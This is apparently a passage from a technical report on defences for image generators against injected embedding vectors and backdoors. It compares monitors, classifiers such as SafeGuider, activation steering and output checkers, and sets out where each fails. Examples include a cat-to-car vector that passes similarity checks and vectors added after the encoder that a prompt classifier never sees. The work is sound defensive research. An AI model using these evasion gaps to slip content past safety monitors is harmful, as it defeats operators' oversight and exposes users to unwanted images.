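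*TokenScanner* (2026) describes a way to search LoRA files for backdoor triggers with less computation. It scans the whole vocabulary without generating any images, and it needs neither examples of tampered files nor any knowledge of the trigger or its target. LoRA files are the obvious place to start because Hugging Face found in June 2026 that they made up more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints it examined. But the scanner looks for backdoors in files that change a model's weights, which embedding files don't do. A similar tool for embedding files would be useful to sites that share them.

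### Encoding the prompt a second time

A service that accepts only text has a strong check because a text encoder gives the same output for the same words, apart from tiny rounding differences. The operator can keep a trusted copy of the encoder on a separate machine, encode the prompt again and compare the output, row by row, with the conditioning sequence that the generator received. An added vector would appear as a difference or an extra row, wherever it entered the pipeline. The comparison would also reveal a tampered encoder if the prompt contained its trigger.

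The operator does not need to know what the foreign vector means, so the check works equally well whether the vector represents a car or something harmful. It should also raise very few false alarms. With a CLIP encoder, the check adds little computation compared with dozens of generation steps. If the encoder is a large language model, an operator might check only a sample of requests.

The comparison must allow for legitimate vectors, such as the safety embeddings that PromptGuard appends to every prompt, which are easy to account for because the operator knows their exact values. The check does not help if an attacker has altered both copies of the encoder or added ordinary words to the prompt before encoding. No one seems to have published a test of it as a defence against injected vectors, so the argument for it is based on how encoders work.

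### Distance, length and similarity

If users are allowed to load their own embedding files, the generator will often receive vectors that do not match any words. An embedding monitor then has to distinguish the suspicious ones from the rest.

#### Distance from known words

A monitor placed before the encoder can compare each incoming embedding with every row in the token embedding table and flag it if even the nearest row is far away. This would catch many of the vectors that Liu and colleagues found, but it would probably also flag a harmless textual inversion file for a watercolour style.

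A monitor placed after the encoder has no fixed table to compare vectors with, because the encoder's output for "cat" depends on the words before it. The monitor would need a large sample of normal outputs instead, and a vector could be unusual simply because the user wrote an unusual sentence.

#### Unusual length

A vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, takes almost no time to calculate. Checking it is a good way to detect corrupted files and crude attempts to outweigh the prompt with very large numbers. It is less reliable against vectors like those from SAGE, which may not be especially long.

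#### Similarity to the written prompt

A monitor could also encode the user's words alone and the full input, then compare the two embeddings by CLIP similarity. A low score would suggest that something had changed the meaning.

Monitoring embeddings by similarity can fail. With the cat-to-car vector added, the input had a similarity of 0.742 to "A photo of a cat" and 0.546 to "A photo of a car". A monitor that selected the closer description would select the cat, but the generator produced an image of a car.

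A fixed threshold is not much better. A similarity limit of 0.7 would let this input through, while 0.8 would catch it but might also reject harmless embedding files that change a picture's style. No one has published how far such files usually move a prompt. Existing systems use lower limits, under which the altered input would still count as "cat". The NIRVANA cache lets two prompts share a half-finished picture at a similarity of about 0.65, and the SafeGuider defence accepts an edited prompt as faithful to the original at 0.5.

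If the vector enters after the encoder, the usual CLIP similarity stays at 1, and the test fails completely.

### SafeGuider

An operator can train a classifier on examples instead of using a fixed rule. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, built one that takes the end-of-text vector as input. They chose this vector because, in every prompt they examined, the end-of-text token drew on the other tokens more than any other token did. They also found that the end-of-text vectors of harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters.

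#### Classifying the prompt

The classifier is a network with three layers. It takes the 768 numbers of the end-of-text vector and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues collected 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 harmful prompts in disguised wording and 2,000 harmful prompts containing odd strings of symbols. They used about 80% of these 19,860 examples for training, which reduces this sum:

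loss = −(average of log p over harmless prompts) − (average of log(1 − p) over harmful prompts)

Here p is the safety score. The first term is small when harmless prompts score near 1, and the second is small when harmful prompts score near 0. Each group has its own average, so the two groups count equally even if one has more examples.

A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the generator. For the rest, SafeGuider tries to produce an acceptable picture instead of refusing.

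#### Editing the prompt

The program first removes each token in turn and measures how much the safety score improves. It then removes combinations of tokens, keeping the six most promising versions at each stage, for up to 25 stages. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 and a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The user gets an image generated from the remaining tokens.

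#### Results and false alarms

Qi and colleagues compared SafeGuider with other filters on nine sets of harmful prompts, six of them from collections they had not used in training. They measured false alarms on harmless captions from Conceptual Captions, which also supplied the training captions, and from COCO, which did not.

| Filter | Harmful prompts missed, lowest and highest result | Harmless prompts flagged, Conceptual Captions | Harmless prompts flagged, COCO |
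|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.9% to 99.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 2.1% to 85.2% | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| AWS Comprehend | 13.0% to 89.0% | 4.0% | 1.25% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 0.01% to 47.7% | 29.4% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 0.8% to 33.7% | 72.8% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 0.01% to 5.48% | 0.70% | 0.15% |

SafeGuider clearly missed the fewest harmful prompts. It also raised few false alarms, although Azure matched it on COCO. The COCO set apparently had about 2,000 captions, so a false alarm rate of 0.15% means about three false alarms, and the true rate could easily be two or three times as high.

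The highest miss rate, 5.48%, counts only prompts that the classifier wrongly passed, so it is not the share of unsafe pictures that users would receive. Some pictures still contained unwanted content even after the classifier caught the prompt and SafeGuider edited it. Across the test sets, the complete system removed 82% to 93% of explicit content and 93% to 96% of other harmful content, according to automatic detectors.

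SafeGuider hardly changed harmless pictures. Their average CLIP similarity to the captions was 0.2750 with SafeGuider and 0.2752 without it for Conceptual Captions, and the two scores were identical for COCO. On the test set with the highest miss rate, SafeGuider performed similarly on newer models, missing 5.37% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.44% for FLUX.1. Qi and colleagues had to train a new classifier for FLUX.1's T5 encoder.

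According to the paper's table of running times, the classifier adds 0.04 seconds to the 65 seconds needed for each prompt, although the accompanying text implies about four seconds. The complete system adds about 12 seconds on average, mostly because of the editing search, which runs only when the classifier flags a prompt.

#### The end-of-text vector and injected inputs

All these results come from written prompts. A vector added before the encoder would change the end-of-text vector, and the classifier might flag it if the new meaning was harmful. The classifier would probably not flag a vector that added a car to the image, because its training covered only unsafe content.

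Adding a vector after the encoder does not change the end-of-text vector. SafeGuider would therefore give the request the same score as the user's words alone, whatever the added vector made the generator draw. This is an inference from the order of the steps, not a test result, but it holds however well the classifier is trained. A monitor can detect such a vector only if it reads the final conditioning sequence, after the last point where anything can be added.

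### Reading the whole conditioning sequence

Several newer defences read more than one vector. The classifier in *InGuard* (2026) uses the vectors that go on to the generator. It averages them into one:

ē = (m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + … + m_Le_L) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)

Each e is a vector in the sequence, and each m is 1 for a real token or 0 for padding. The classifier scores the average for pornography, gore and protected characters or brands, and the system blocks prompts that score too high for pornography or gore.

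An added vector would affect this average, but perhaps not by much. "A photo of a cat" has seven tokens, including the start and end tokens, so one extra vector would make up an eighth of the average. For models that do not mark padding, InGuard averages all the rows, so the share would fall to 1 in 78 for Stable Diffusion 1.x. The monitor will miss an added row if the mask marks that row as padding but the generator still uses it.

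A monitor could avoid this dilution by scoring every row separately and using the highest score, but each extra score would be another chance for a false alarm.

*DTVI* (2026) changes the sequence instead of only classifying it. It builds on the observation that unsafe meaning spreads across the whole sequence during encoding. The method removes the parts of the vectors that point in known harmful directions, moves the result further from typical unsafe prompts, and then weakens any remaining unsafe influence during generation. The filter in *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares a prompt with whole collections of harmless and harmful concepts, because comparing it with one concept at a time is less stable. A small network first rearranges the CLIP vectors so that the two groups are easier to separate.

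These methods target harmful written prompts. A more general approach would be to turn the vectors back into words, as GuardT2I does, and compare the result with what the user typed. If the user typed "cat" and the recovered text is "car", the operator gets a readable warning. But GuardT2I flagged about half to three-quarters of the harmless prompts in Qi and colleagues' tests. It was also trained on vectors from real text, so it could translate a vector from another source into meaningless text.

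An attacker who knows how a defence works can design inputs to get past it, so detection rates from fixed test sets are probably higher than they would be against such an attacker.

### Monitoring and steering inside the generator

An added vector can change the picture only by influencing the generator's calculations. A monitor inside the generator can look for that influence even if the vector's source is unknown.

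*T2IShield* (2024) checks the attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture draws on each token. Different words normally have different maps, but in a backdoored model a trigger word can make the other words' maps resemble its own. T2IShield looks for this resemblance. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how the maps change from one generation step to the next.

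Both methods are meant to detect backdoored models, not injected vectors. They might well detect a vector that overrides the prompt by taking most of the attention. A vector that cancels the cat while taking an ordinary share of the attention would be harder to find. Both methods would also need adapting for generators such as FLUX, which process text and image patches together.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers can detect unsafe content during the generator's early steps. They use the generator's response to the prompt and don't require decoding the unfinished picture. Stopping generation at that stage avoids computing the remaining steps. The early steps also settle which object appears, so a similar classifier could perhaps be trained to detect a car forming when the user asked for a cat, but this would be a different task from the published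 one.

#### Conditioned Activation Transport

Steering goes further than monitoring because it changes the generator's calculations as they happen. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) introduced Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), which works on activations, the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another.

They first used a language model to write 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe. One pair, for example, contrasts a person growing lettuce at home with someone growing marijuana in a hidden room. The activations for such a pair should differ mainly in what makes the second prompt unsafe. A small network, T, learns to turn unsafe activations into safe ones by reducing this sum:

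loss = ‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖

Here z_s and z_u are the activations for the safe and unsafe prompts. The first term rewards T for moving unsafe activations to their safe counterparts, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises it for changing activations that are already safe.

During generation, CAT applies the learned change in the second half of the model:

new z = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

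The program averages the activations z over all positions to get z̄, calculates one shift from this average and adds it at every position. The factor α sets the strength of the shift. The gate C equals 1 when the activations look unsafe and 0 otherwise, so that harmless pictures stay the same.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested CAT on two recent models, the diffusion model Z-Image and the autoregressive model Infinity. They compared it with simpler methods, including Linear-ACT, which only rescales and shifts the activations.

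| Model | Method | Unsafe pictures from unsafe prompts | CLIP similarity for harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | None | 33.91% | 0.35 |
| Z-Image | Linear-ACT | 2.61% | 0.22 |
| Z-Image | CAT | 6.96% | 0.33 |
| Infinity | None | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Infinity | Linear-ACT | 2.61% | 0.16 |
| Infinity | CAT | 4.78% | 0.32 |

Linear-ACT produced slightly fewer unsafe pictures than CAT, but largely because it ruined pictures in general. CAT kept harmless pictures close to their captions.

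The gate that gives the method its name contributed less than expected. The best result for Z-Image used no gate, and the best result for Infinity used an older type of gate. With one of the new gates, 34.78% of Z-Image's pictures were still unsafe, slightly more than without any steering. The training penalty for changing safe activations seems to have served much of the gate's purpose.

The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with 230 prompts, which would mean that the number of unsafe pictures from Z-Image fell from 78 to 16. An automatic classifier judged the pictures, and no human checked the results.

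Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested only written prompts. CAT could in principle respond to an added vector, because it reads activations after the vector has taken effect. However, they acknowledge that averaging over all positions may hide a change that affects only a few of them. Because CAT was trained on these pairs, it would not treat a car as unsafe and would not alter it.

### Output checkers

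An output checker examines the image the user would receive, so it works the same way regardless of how a vector entered the system. Large operators combine such checkers with filters on the request. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* describes filters for both prompts and outputs. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a video model, mentions production filters against unwanted outputs.

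OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives much more detail. In the system it describes, classifiers first check the request, then a second model checks all the text and images that go into the generator, as well as the finished picture. The card mentions no check on embeddings, which is understandable because the service takes only text and images.

OpenAI tested these layers with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automatic grader found 685 violations among 3,112 pictures made in standard mode and 464 among 6,944 made in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about a request before drawing.

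| Share of forbidden pictures caught | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| By the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| By the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| By at least one of them | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The combined figures would not apply to an injected vector. If the written prompt is harmless, such as "a photo of a cat", the prompt check has nothing to catch and only the image check remains. The share of forbidden pictures that get through would then rise from 3.9% to 12.7% in standard mode and from 12.5% to 23.1% in thinking mode. This assumes that the checker does equally well on injected pictures, which no one has tested.

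Later versions kept the same basic design. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes an added step that analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together. On a set of difficult prompts, the two versions of the model would have shown users an unsafe picture in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant.

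Images 2.6 followed in November and can make short animations. Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports unsafe results in 1.72% and 2.14% of 3,077 difficult requests for images, again with no significant difference from the previous version. OpenAI acknowledged that animations are harder to check, because the movement can break a rule even if each frame is acceptable on its own.

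These are the company's own tests, and outside tests of other systems have given less favourable results. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, only 52% of outputs from Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% from Seedream 4.5 were safe on a public set of harmful prompts. OpenAI used different prompts and standards, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies, but they do show that a service's safety rate depends heavily on who designs the test.

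### Comparing the picture with the user's words

To catch a harmless override, such as a car in place of a cat, the operator has to check whether the picture shows what the user asked for. The operator can calculate the CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt, or use an object detector, as Liu and colleagues did to find pictures that lacked the cat. A vision-language model can handle more complicated requests because it can answer questions such as "Is there a cat on the sofa?"

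The image check must compare the picture with the words the user typed. If it uses the conditioning sequence instead, it may compare the picture with the altered request and find a good match. If it uses a rewritten prompt, it will miss any change made during rewriting.

Some services already check images against the prompt to improve quality. According to thehuman2ai's summary of press coverage, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with text generation and thinking* (2026), the thinking mode compares its pictures with the original prompt before delivering one. The system card gives no figures for this step, and OpenAI does not present it as a defence against injection.

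Many mismatches between prompt and picture occur without an attack. Liu and colleagues tested five kinds of object that are hard to draw, using plain prompts and random starting noise. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced an unrelated picture 2.7% of the time, Stable Diffusion 1.5 9.2% and GLIDE 50.5%. Detecting a mismatch is still useful because the user would want another picture whatever the cause.

This check cannot catch additions that fit the request, such as a can of lemonade beside the cat, but the remedies for planted logos address some of these.

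### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if injections are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in a million contain an injected vector, and that a monitor detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, since no one knows how common injections are. The monitor would then raise

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms, and
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

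About one alarm in a thousand is real (9.5 / 10,009.5), so an operator that refused every flagged request would turn away about a thousand innocent users for each injection it stopped.

False alarms become unmanageable for a large service. OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 40 million false alarms every week.

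Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real much more than detecting the last 5% of injections, which would hardly change it. With SafeGuider's lowest false-alarm rate, 0.15%, about one alarm in 160 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one request in 100,000. A classifier is unlikely to achieve that rate, but encoding the prompt a second time and comparing the two results might, because they should agree almost exactly.

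When a check finds that a picture does not match the prompt, the service can also encode the user's words with a trusted encoder, leave out every other vector and draw the picture again from the same starting noise. If a missing cat, for example, appears this time, something other than the words probably removed it, and the operator should look at the vectors from the first attempt. If the cat is still missing, the generator probably can't handle the prompt, as with "a photo of a cat fighting fish". The user waits a little longer but doesn't get a refusal, and the service draws a second picture only when the first fails the check.
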